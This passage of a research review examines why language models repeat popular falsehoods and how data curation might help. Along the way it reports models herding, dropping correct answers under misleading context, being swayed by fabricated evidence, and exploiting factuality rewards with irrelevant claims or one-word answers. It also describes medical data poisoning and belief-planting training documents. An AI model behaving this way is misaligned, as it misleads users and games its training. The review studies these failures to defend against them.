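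Asking the model how sure it is gives mixed results. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. On the same kind of score as in the table, stated confidence scored 0.96 and 0.94, while agreement among extra samples scored only 0.77 and 0.79. For 6 of the two models' 17 errors, all three extra samples gave the same wrong answer. But *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports scores of only 0.28 to 0.36 for stated confidence in four families of open models, well below 0.5, which means the models tended to state more confidence in inventions than in correct answers. The favourable result is fragile because it rests on only 17 errors, and the two studies used different questions and models. Stated confidence evidently depends too much on the model and the question to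 be a general safeguard.

Many current models reason in writing before they answer, which seems to make their remaining errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3 on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with reasoning switched on and off. For each problem, Althoubi sampled eight answers and calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong ones were identical. If a model gives five wrong answers and four of them match, that chance is (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 60%. Reasoning raised the average chance in all ten comparisons, typically by about 13 percentage points.

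With reasoning on, the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right also fell from 37% to 14%. Users of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer errors, but repeated sampling is less likely to expose any one of them. In the smaller model, higher-probability answers were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. These were exam problems, in which a wrong answer usually comes from a faulty step rather than a common belief, so the effect on myths remains untested.

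### Does a more popular error get more confidence?

None of these experiments measured how popular the wrong answers were. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Popular but Wrong*. They asked six models who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born. For each answer, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mentioned both the answer and the subject of the question. They measured confidence by token probability, which averaged 0.77 for wrong answers on a test set with roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

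The models were more confident in wrong answers that appeared more often alongside the subject. After the researchers controlled for other measures of popularity, the rank correlation between confidence and co-occurrence was 0.18 to 0.50 for films and 0.14 to 0.66 for songs. It did not weaken in larger models of the same family. It was close to zero for basketball players, possibly because few articles mention both a player and a wrong city.

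This links confidence to association, and it may have little to do with false claims. An article can name a film's producer beside its title without saying that the producer directed it. A model that names the producer as the director has confused two facts, as with Rowling and her publisher. Ni and colleagues also had no access to the models' training data, and they stress that their results are correlations. Right answers appeared with the subject more often than wrong ones did, so on these questions popularity was generally a sign that an answer was right.

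*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) reports that models were less likely to classify hedged misinformation as false when the statement's estimated frequency was higher. That analysis was exploratory, and it concerns how models judge a statement, which can differ from how confidently they would make it.

No one seems to have published a test comparing a model's confidence in a false claim with the number of training documents that assert it. Researchers could run one with existing material, because Jia and colleagues have already estimated the support ratios of disputed medical claims in open corpora, and anyone can read the token probabilities of the open models trained on them. If a model matches the frequencies in its training data, the probability it assigns to a false claim should rise with the claim's support ratio. Researchers could also plant the same falsehood in two corpora, as independent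 reports in one and as copies of a single report in the other. A model that took copying into account would be less confident in the falsehood when trained on the copies.

The training experiments by Churina and colleagues give only a partial answer. Their models did not become more hesitant as the share of false statements rose, but the researchers did not measure probabilities.

### Can a second model catch the error?

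People often check one model's answer with another. This works well if the models fail on different questions, but they have mostly learned from the same web. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the first, which had 71 models, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On the second, which had 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Accurate models made the most similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

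When models share errors, a majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

This doesn't prove that the models learned the same errors from the web. Exam writers design wrong options to be tempting, and a model that makes a common reasoning mistake will pick the option designed for that mistake. Random guessing is therefore too low a baseline for such questions.

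The figures also conflict less with the small overlaps in Tan and colleagues' study than they seem to. Kim and colleagues' 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues' 9.6% covers every question on which the first model repeated an error, including those the second got right. If the second model got a fifth of those questions wrong, and gave the same wrong answer as the first on half of that fifth, the overlap would be 10%.

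A formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, shows how much correlation matters. Two models judge whether statements are true. Of the false statements, the first model accepts a share p₁ and the second a share p₂. The correlation between their errors is ρ, which is 0 if the errors are independent. The share of false statements that both models accept, called *false agreement*, is

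p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1−p₁)) × √(p₂(1−p₂))

If each model accepts 10% of false statements and the errors are independent, both accept 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 3.7%. The second model then catches 63% of the first model's errors instead of 90%.

Checking with a second model is still worthwhile on average, but the errors it misses may be mostly popular myths. Both models would accept the same 3.7% of false statements if 3.2% were myths that both accept and all their other errors were independent. The second model would then catch 93% of the first model's other errors but none of the myths. Nearly nine in ten of the false statements that passed both models would be myths, and users would trust them more after checking.

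Gorbett and colleagues measured false agreement in 15 open models with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. On average, both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false statements, judging by their written answers. Choosing models from different families helped very little, and the checking model's accuracy matters more than who made it. In one analysis, mixing families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, false agreement rose slightly.

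They also looked for shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, a program can test models with two separate questions, whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and whether it is invisible. If two models answer yes to both, they must share an error. But two models that have thoroughly learned the myth will answer yes to the first and no to the second, and the check misses the error because their answers are consistent.

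### Models that see one another's answers

When models work in groups, each may see what the others have answered, much like people on a forum. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, a 2006 online experiment in which people chose songs to download, to test whether models herd. The study used 13 models and gave each run of a model an invented person's background and musical tastes. Each run chose four titles from a list of 48 new songs, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend.

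For every model, the researchers set up one group whose members could not see each other's choices. In eight other groups, each member saw how many recommendations every song had received so far. In the final eight, the researchers also sorted the songs by popularity, as a question site sorts answers. All groups started with counts of zero.

Every model herded, and the gap between the recommendations of groups that saw the counts and those of the independent group, which did not, was on average about nine times as large for the models as for people. It was about four times as large when the list was also ordered by popularity. With only the counts visible, the first 30 members' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal to the independent group did in 12 of the 13 models. This was true of all 13 when the list was also ordered by popularity, the only condition in which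 it was true of Music Lab's human participants. Hashemi and colleagues also report that the models were worse than people at correcting a bad start.

Reasoning models followed the crowd less. When the list was ordered by popularity, GPT-5 came close to the human level, while Gemma 3 4B, a small model, deviated more than eight times as much as people did. Newer and stronger models may therefore have less of this problem.

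The comparison with people is loose. Music Lab used different songs, which its participants heard and downloaded, while the models only read lyrics. Each group consisted of copies of one model, so its members probably had less varied tastes than a human crowd, despite their invented backgrounds. Above all, choosing between songs has no right answer, so the experiment shows herding in matters of taste but can't show how often models would abandon a correct fact.

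Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, took 995 factual questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 samples and added misleading context, such as other models agreeing on a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their main experiments, which used milder interference, it mostly fell by between 11% and 29%. A model that gives the same answer in every sample may still change it when given misleading context.

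As in the urn experiments, judgments are more informative when they are independent. A user who consults five models learns more by asking them separately than by having them exchange answers first, although separate models can still share an error from their training.

### Does the model mark the error as false internally?

A model might repeat a misconception even though its activations encode that the claim is false. The model would then already contain the right answer, and developers might be able to get the model to state it. To check for this, researchers train a *truth probe* on a model's activations for statements labelled true or false, then apply the probe to new statements.

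Models may encode information that their answers don't show. Probes did much better than chance even on the errors that Tan and colleagues' models repeated every time, though less well than on other errors. Joshi and colleagues' small arithmetic models also encoded both answers, but the researchers' probe on real misconceptions did only a little better than guessing.

Changing the activations is a stronger test than reading them. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues averaged a model's activations separately for right and wrong answers, then added a multiple of the difference while the model was answering. This pushes the model towards the state it is usually in when it is right. The method adds no facts, so it should work mainly where the model has already learned the answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions the model had earlier answered correctly six times, but only 5% to 7%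 on questions it had never got right.

A popular falsehood that the model had learned thoroughly would belong to the second group, where the method had little effect. But that group also includes questions on which the model had learned nothing, and the researchers did not separate the two cases. So the result can't show whether a model that always repeats a myth has also stored the correction.

Probes on different models also make similar mistakes. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, both probes in a pair accepted 9.1% of the false statements, compared with 13.3% for written answers. The rate was lower only because each probe was more accurate. The correlation between errors was 0.28 for the probes and 0.25 for the written answers. If models generally represented their shared errors as false internally, the probes' errors should have been less correlated than those in the written answers.

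One explanation is that the models' activations contain the same mistakes as their answers. Another is that the probes detect something other than truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is both true and widely believed, so a probe trained on such statements could learn to recognise common belief instead. Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes trained without labels detected features unrelated to truth.

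Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by training a probe on ordinary facts, then testing it on little-known truths and on popular misconceptions that the model repeats. If the probe marked the misconceptions as false and the little-known truths as true, the model would have the right answer stored alongside the wrong one. If it did the reverse, the probe would be tracking what people believe, and it would fail in the cases where a check is most needed.

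## Which data curation remedies work?

A second model or a probe may miss the errors that a model has learned most thoroughly, so it would be better to keep the model from learning them. Developers can try to do this by removing copies from the training data, filtering out bad documents, showing the model where each document came from, correcting the votes or adding better text.

Researchers usually judge data curation remedies by scores on general benchmarks, which are a poor guide to truthfulness. The review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* describes models that gave more harmful answers after training on a little medical misinformation but could still do well on common benchmarks. A remedy can therefore raise benchmark scores without reducing how often a model repeats myths.

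### Removing copies

If a thousand pages copy one person's answer, a developer can keep only one of them, so that the number of times the answer appears in the training data is closer to the amount of evidence behind it. The simplest method removes exact copies. A program computes a short code from each document or passage, and identical texts get identical codes. *Merlin* (2026) cites earlier work in which this made models recite training text about ten times less often, though a model can still repeat a claim without reciting the passage it came from.

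A common method for near copies is MinHash. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a version in which the program lists every run of five consecutive words in a document and computes 14 groups of 8 numbers from the list. The chance that two documents agree on any one number is s, the share of all their five-word runs that appear in both. The program treats them as copies if all eight numbers agree in at least one group, which has a probability of

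1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

MinHash catches 92% of copies when the two texts share 80% of their combined five-word runs (s = 0.8), but only 5% when they share half (s = 0.5). If someone copies an answer and changes every tenth word, each change alters five runs, so half of the original runs survive. The two texts then share 0.5 / 1.5 = 1/3 of their combined runs, and MinHash catches the copy about 0.2% of the time. This is why, as *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out, paraphrased and redundant pages remain in carefully deduplicated corpora.

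*Semantic deduplication* is meant to catch paraphrases too. A small model turns each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a program removes documents whose lists are very similar.

Suppose 60 of 100 documents repeat a falsehood from a single post. Thirty are exact copies of the post, 20 are lightly edited and 10 retell it in new words. The other 40 documents are correct, and their writers worked independently. If each method worked perfectly, the counts would be:

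| Copies removed | False documents | Correct documents | Share that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Exact | 31 | 40 | 44% |
| Exact and near | 11 | 40 | 22% |
| All with the same meaning | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Here, removing exact copies is enough to make the true claim more common than the false one. Semantic deduplication then undoes much of the gain, because it treats 40 independent confirmations the same way as 60 copies. Counting the evidence properly would require data on who had copied whom.

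Deduplication can also favour a falsehood. If 30 of the 40 correct documents were exact copies of an encyclopedia entry and all 60 false ones were retellings, removing exact copies would leave 11 correct documents and raise the false share from 60% to 85%. *LLM360 K2* (2025) raises the concern that heavy deduplication may remove a signal of quality, because people repost articles they think well of. *FineWeb2* puts some copies back, but people also repost popular rumours, so this can restore a falsehood's lead.

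Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that paraphrased copies matter more for capable models. They compared how training on a document and on altered versions of it, including translations into Chinese, French and German, would adjust a model's parameters. In weaker models, the adjustments depended largely on surface features such as the language. In stronger models, a text and its translation produced similar adjustments, so a reworded copy acted more like an exact one.

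Kazdan and colleagues estimate how many independent documents a set of n documents is worth:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

K is the number of distinct meanings in the set, and ρ, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how similarly the model responds to different wordings of the same meaning. At ρ = 0.5, a thousand retellings of a single claim are worth about two independent documents. The other 998 still affect the model, because the adjustments they cause point in the same direction and reinforce one another. Kazdan and colleagues did not study false claims, and their training runs used exact repeats and models with at most 344 million parameters.

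*FineWeb2* compares models trained on 350 billion tokens in each of several languages, before and after near copies were removed from the data. General performance mostly improved, though the gains varied widely between languages. The paper does not test whether removing near copies made the models repeat fewer popular falsehoods.

### Filtering for quality

*DataComp-LM* tried semantic deduplication and several other filters, then chose a classifier trained partly on high-scoring Reddit explanations and kept the 10% of documents that the classifier scored highest. *GneissWeb* (2025) uses the same classifier, so Reddit votes have influenced more than one corpus.

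Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, examined what such classifiers select. A developer trains the classifier to distinguish a small set of good documents from ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier gives each document the score

g / (g + w)

where g is how probable the document is among the good examples and w is how probable it is on the web. A document that is ten times as probable among the good examples scores 10/11, or 0.91, whether or not its claims are true.

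Small models trained on the filtered text generally scored higher on a school science test as the filter became stricter. But some models trained on heavily filtered text were worse at predicting the good examples than a model trained on unfiltered text, so the filter was not simply finding text like those examples. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that quality, as the classifiers measure it, is close to similarity in style or subject.

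*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tests the effect of style directly by having a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. The average score from the FineWeb-Edu classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49 on its five-point scale, and scores from two other classifiers rose more. Between 5% and 7% of the pages went from a score of two or less to passing the usual threshold of three.

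Part of the problem is the ratings the classifiers learned from. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the language model that had supplied ratings. The researchers chose the pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary pages. They also did not test false claims, but a myth in encyclopedic prose would probably pass these filters more easily than a correct answer in slang. Models also tend to give more weight to formal text, which could add to the myth's advantage.

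Quality filters also change the subject matter of a corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that the FineWeb-Edu filter increased the share of text on education and history and reduced the share on business and entertainment. Removing forums altogether would remove the comments that correct bad answers along with the errors. The model might also lose knowledge that appears mainly on forums, such as fixes for rare software faults or the words patients use for their symptoms.

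### Filtering for truth

Some developers use a model to score training documents for accuracy as well as style. *Edu-QuRating* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give documents separate scores for factual accuracy, engagement and teaching structure. It scored 322 million documents and kept those above the median on all three, which left 16%, compared with the 12.5% that would have passed if the scores had been unrelated. Filtering on accuracy alone would have kept half the corpus, so the other two requirements removed a further 34% of it.

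Using a model to filter out false documents can backfire if the model makes the same error. Of the Dolma documents that take a side on whether fluoride is linked to cancer, 61% claim that it is. Suppose the filter removes 90% of the documents that contradict the model's answer and 10% of those that match it. If the model's answer is correct, about 6 false and 35 correct documents remain out of every 100, so the false share falls to 15%. If its answer is wrong, about 55 false and 4 correct documents remain, and the false share rises to 93%. Adding a second model may not prevent this, since models share many errors.

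A model judge can also identify a claim as false on its own but accept it when a page argues for it persuasively. In *The Facade of Truth*, GPT-5 identified 96% of realistic false claims as false when it saw them alone. When the claims came with fabricated evidence, it identified 64% after one round of the fabrication procedure and 59% after two. A corpus filter also has to judge claims alongside the arguments of the people who made them.

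A developer could instead compare documents with one another and remove those that contradict the majority. This filter would remove scattered errors but miss errors that most documents share. It could also delete correct minority views, such as the 2013 Stack Overflow answer that replaced the accepted advice to use DES.

A *knowledge graph*, a database of relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases, can be used to check a model's answers without relying on the model's memory. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning* (2025), Alber and colleagues used one to screen medical models' answers and caught 91.9% of harmful content. The F1 score, which combines that figure with the share of flagged content that was actually harmful, was 85.7%, which implies that about one flag in five was a false alarm. The researchers screened answers rather than training documents,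 and the method needs a reliable database for each subject.

Even a good filter may leave too much misinformation behind. In the same study, replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation was enough to produce harmful models. If misinformation made up 0.1% of a corpus, a filter that removed 99% of it would leave about the same 0.001%.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) measured how removing documents related to a fact affects whether a model learns it. They repeated short stretches of OLMo 2's early training after replacing documents related to facts the model had learned during those stretches. To suppress the fact that Paris is the capital of France, for example, they first replaced every document that mentioned both names. Across all the targeted facts, this affected 0.5% to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 percentage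 points above the score for always guessing the most common answer. It fell to that score only when they replaced every document that mentioned either name, which was 17% to 44% of the documents.

If falsehoods behave like these facts, removing the pages that state a myth will weaken it but may not eliminate it. A filter applied from the start of training might do better, because these models had already been trained on earlier documents about the same facts. Removing every page that mentions the subject would also delete the corrections.

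### Checking facts during post-training

Developers have much less text to check in post-training. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) compares several ways of choosing that text. The researchers trained three assistants on short descriptions and tested them on new subjects. In one version, the descriptions came from Wikipedia. In the others, the model wrote its own, and the researchers kept a random selection of its claims, only those that Wikipedia supported, or only those that a probe on the model's activations classed as true. Every version had the same number of claims. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B on biographies.

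| Training text | Claims supported by Wikipedia | Claims per answer | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Model's own, random claims | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own, supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own, classed as true by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

Much of the gain came from shorter answers and more refusals, since even training on randomly chosen claims raised accuracy to 53.4%. Choosing claims with the probe raised it to 76.6%, but that model gave only about 8 correct claims per answer, compared with about 19 before the training.

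The probe probably did best because it taught the model to state only what it already knew. This helps prevent invented details, which are likely to cause most errors in biographies, but it gives little protection against popular falsehoods, because a probe may classify a widely believed claim as true.

Other attempts to reward factual answers have done poorly when retested. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) rebuilt five published methods and applied them to the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. None significantly improved on the original model, with two exceptions on tests of long answers. Two methods lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, by about 25 and 18 points.

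The rewards explain some of these failures. One method rewarded any claim that evidence supported, even an irrelevant one, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims. Another rewarded short answers so strongly that the model replied to requests for long ones with a single word. The researchers sometimes used less training than the original papers, so their results don't prove that the methods can't work.

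Removing false documents also can't stop a model from inventing answers. Kalai and colleagues showed that even a model trained on an error-free corpus has to guess about rare facts. *HALoGEN* (2025) shows that the share of errors with a source in the corpus varies by subject. About 72% of the software packages one model invented appeared somewhere in a pretraining corpus. When models invented meetings between historical figures, the two names rarely appeared in the same document, so a filter would have had little to remove.

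### Showing the model where text came from

Developers can repeat documents from the sources they trust more in the training data. If 60 forum posts repeat a myth and 5 reference pages correct it, each reference page would have to appear 12 times to even the counts. If a thousand posts repeated the myth, each page would have to appear 200 times. That much repetition can waste training and lead the model to memorise the pages instead of learning from them.

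Curators can also put each document's web address before its text. The model can then learn that "visible from the Moon" is more likely after a trivia forum's address than after an encyclopedia's. This doesn't require deleting anything, so the model keeps the forum's useful knowledge.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that a model trained with each document's URL added to the text needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score of a model trained without URLs on 100 billion, across nine general tasks. Labels for topic or educational quality did not speed up training. The tasks measured general ability, so the result doesn't show that the model sided with better sources when sources disagreed.

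*Taken out of context* (2023) tested that question on a small scale. Researchers further trained models on descriptions of invented chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which contradicted each other. Other examples, without a named source, agreed with one outlet more often than the other. The models learned to give answers that matched the outlet these examples supported more often. As in the experiment with invented newspapers, this preference came from agreement with other text, so it could favour the wrong source where most of the data repeats a myth.

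Source labels also have a practical weakness, because people don't put a web address before their questions. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested labels on artificial languages and found that training with them helped when prompts were long, but made models worse at working out what kind of text they were continuing when prompts were short. Many questions to assistants are short. A developer could add a trusted address to every prompt, and *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that addresses in prompts can steer a model.

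Someone must still decide which sources deserve trust. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) argues that reliability ratings shouldn't decide whether a claim is true, partly because people can dispute the ratings. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that a source's credibility depends on the claim. A single rating for a whole forum would give its recipes and its medical advice the same weight.

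### Correcting votes

Developers who use votes to choose text or train reward models could first try to remove the effects of herding and position. Liu and colleagues designed their counterfactual voting adjustment to estimate how people would have voted if every answer had been in the same place with evenly split earlier votes. It models the chance that a vote is positive as

1 / (1 + e^−(q + λR + νL + β/(1+D)))

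where q is the answer's quality, R the share of earlier votes that were positive, L its relative length and D its position, with 1 at the top. The program finds the values that best explain the whole sequence of votes. If an answer was already popular and at the top of the page, those advantages explain part of each new upvote, so the vote adds less to q.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with pairs of answers that have the same final score:

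| Votes for answer A | Votes for answer B | Estimated quality of A | Estimated quality of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three up, all in first place | Three up, all in second place | 0.466 | 0.486 |
| Three down, all in first place | Three down, all in second place | −0.467 | −0.486 |
| Up, up, up, down, down, down | Up, down, up, down, up, down | −0.146 | −0.118 |

In the last row, both answers stayed in the same position. A ends up below B because A's second and third upvotes followed the majority and so count for less, while its first downvotes went against the majority and so count for more.

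The researchers then compared rankings of real answers with two stand-ins for quality, the tone of users' comments and GPT-4o's ratings of helpfulness. The corrected rankings matched these more closely than the raw scores did in about 80% of the 120 Stack Exchange communities. In the politics community, the correction raised the rank correlation with GPT-4o's ratings from 0.08 to 0.26. If there were no ties, the corrected ranking would put 63% of answer pairs in the same order as GPT-4o, compared with 54% for the raw scores.

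Neither stand-in measures truth, and GPT-4o may share the voters' misconceptions. The method also can't correct an error that voters make independently, such as upvoting the insecure certificate fix because it works. The study didn't include training a language model on the corrected votes. These votes would probably help a reward model most where wrong answers tend to come first and collect early votes.

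The "surprisingly popular" method, which Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed in 2017, can overrule a mistaken majority. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of people say the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and they expect 90% of others to agree. The other 40% know it isn't but also know the myth is popular, so they expect 80% to say "visible". The average prediction is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% = 86%. Only 60% say "visible", so that answer is less popular than predicted. "Not visible" gets 40% instead of the predicted 14%, so the method picks it.

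This works when the people who know the truth also know that others are mistaken. It fails when nobody knows the truth, as may happen with obscure security flaws. It can also pick a conspiracy theory that few people believe, if that is still more than people expect. If 20% of a forum's users believe that vaccines contain microchips, but users predict on average that only 10% do, the false answer is the surprisingly popular one.

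Web pages and vote counts don't include these predictions, so developers can't apply the method to an existing corpus. They could use it when they pay people to compare answers for post-training, but they would have to ask an extra question for each comparison.

### Adding corrections

A developer who knows that a claim is false can use the frequency effect to correct it. If 60 documents repeat a myth and 40 contradict it, adding 21 corrections means the documents that contradict the myth would outnumber those that repeat it. Nadkarni and colleagues found support for this approach when they moved documents that mentioned both names in a fact to an earlier stage of training, replacing 1% to 10% of the text there. The models learned more of the targeted facts by that stage, while their accuracy on other facts barely changed.

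Simply labelling a document as false is less effective. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on invented documents that asserted false claims, each starting with a warning that it was meant to make models believe something false. The models easily recognised the warning when asked whether the documents were trustworthy, but training on the documents still changed their beliefs. The warnings made a difference only for the most outrageous claims.

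*Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes adding false claims to a later round of training, each marked as false and paired with the correct information. These examples would make up 5% to 10% of the text in that round. The correct information matters because a warning alone gives the model nothing to learn in place of the myth. But a correction can restore a fact without restoring the decisions that depend on it, as happened in Tian and Rizoiu's experiments with false capitals. Developers also have to know which myths to correct, so this remedy best suits well-known ones.

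### Rewriting the web

Developers can produce far more text by having a model rewrite existing pages. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) compares ways of doing this by average scores on tests of factual knowledge, reading and reasoning, and uses the best one to create 486 billion tokens. These scores don't show whether rewriting removed popular falsehoods or repeated them.

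Rewriting training documents can turn a minority falsehood into a majority one. Suppose 40 of 100 documents repeat a myth and the other 60 contradict it. A quality filter picks eight well-written documents, six of which repeat the myth, and a model writes ten new versions of each. Adding these to the originals gives 100 documents that repeat the myth and 80 that contradict it, which raises the false share from 40% to 56%. A search for near copies won't find the new versions because they use different words. Kazdan and colleagues found that documents become close in meaning at a much smaller corpus size in rewritten text than in ordinary web text.

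The rewriting model can introduce its own errors, and because it writes all the text, it may repeat the same mistake many times. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) estimates how often factual errors occur in text from models trained to write new documents related to existing ones. A language model judged 10,000 documents from each source and found errors in 15.1% of those from the smaller version of the experiment and 8.7% of those from the larger one, both higher than the rate for real web text. About a third of the documents contained nothing to check. Among the rest, the error rates were 23% and 13%.

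*It's All Training* (2026) tries to limit such errors by tying each fact a model should memorise to a real Wikipedia passage. It warns that without this kind of check, the errors of the model that writes the text pass to the model that learns from it. However, any mistake in a Wikipedia passage would still reach every version of the text based on that passage.

The table separates evidence about truthfulness from evidence about general performance.

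| Remedy | What it could prevent | Effect on truthfulness | Effect on general performance | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing exact and near copies | Copies making a claim look common | Not measured | Mostly positive in *FineWeb2*, but varied by language | Misses paraphrases and can remove copies of correct text |
| Semantic deduplication | Paraphrases making a claim look common | Not measured | *DataComp-LM* preferred a quality classifier | Removes independent confirmation |
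| Quality classifiers | Poor pages entering the corpus | Not measured | Positive in Nait Saada and colleagues' tests | Favours style and loses forum knowledge |
| Removing documents by content | False claims entering the corpus | Weakened recall of true facts in Nadkarni and colleagues' tests; myths untested | Little change on other facts | Judges may believe the myth and remove corrections |
| Fact-checked post-training | Errors surviving post-training | Large gains on biographies in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*; no reliable gain in Amatya and colleagues' comparison | Not measured in the biography tests | Shorter answers and more refusals |
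| Source labels | Unreliable sources outvoting reliable ones | Models followed the more reliable of two invented outlets | Same scores with 40% less text in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* | Can hurt on short prompts |
| Counterfactual voting adjustment | Early votes and position misleading a reward model | Not measured; rankings moved closer to GPT-4o's ratings | No model trained | Leaves errors that voters share |
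| "Surprisingly popular" method | A mistaken majority deciding the answer | Not tested on training data | Not tested on training data | Needs predictions from people and can pick a conspiracy theory |
| Added corrections | False documents outnumbering correct ones | Restored direct answers in Tian and Rizoiu's tests, but not always decisions | Not measured | Developers must know the myth |
| Rewritten text | Poor or scarce text | More factual errors than real text in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* | Main basis for choosing methods | Can multiply an error in new words |
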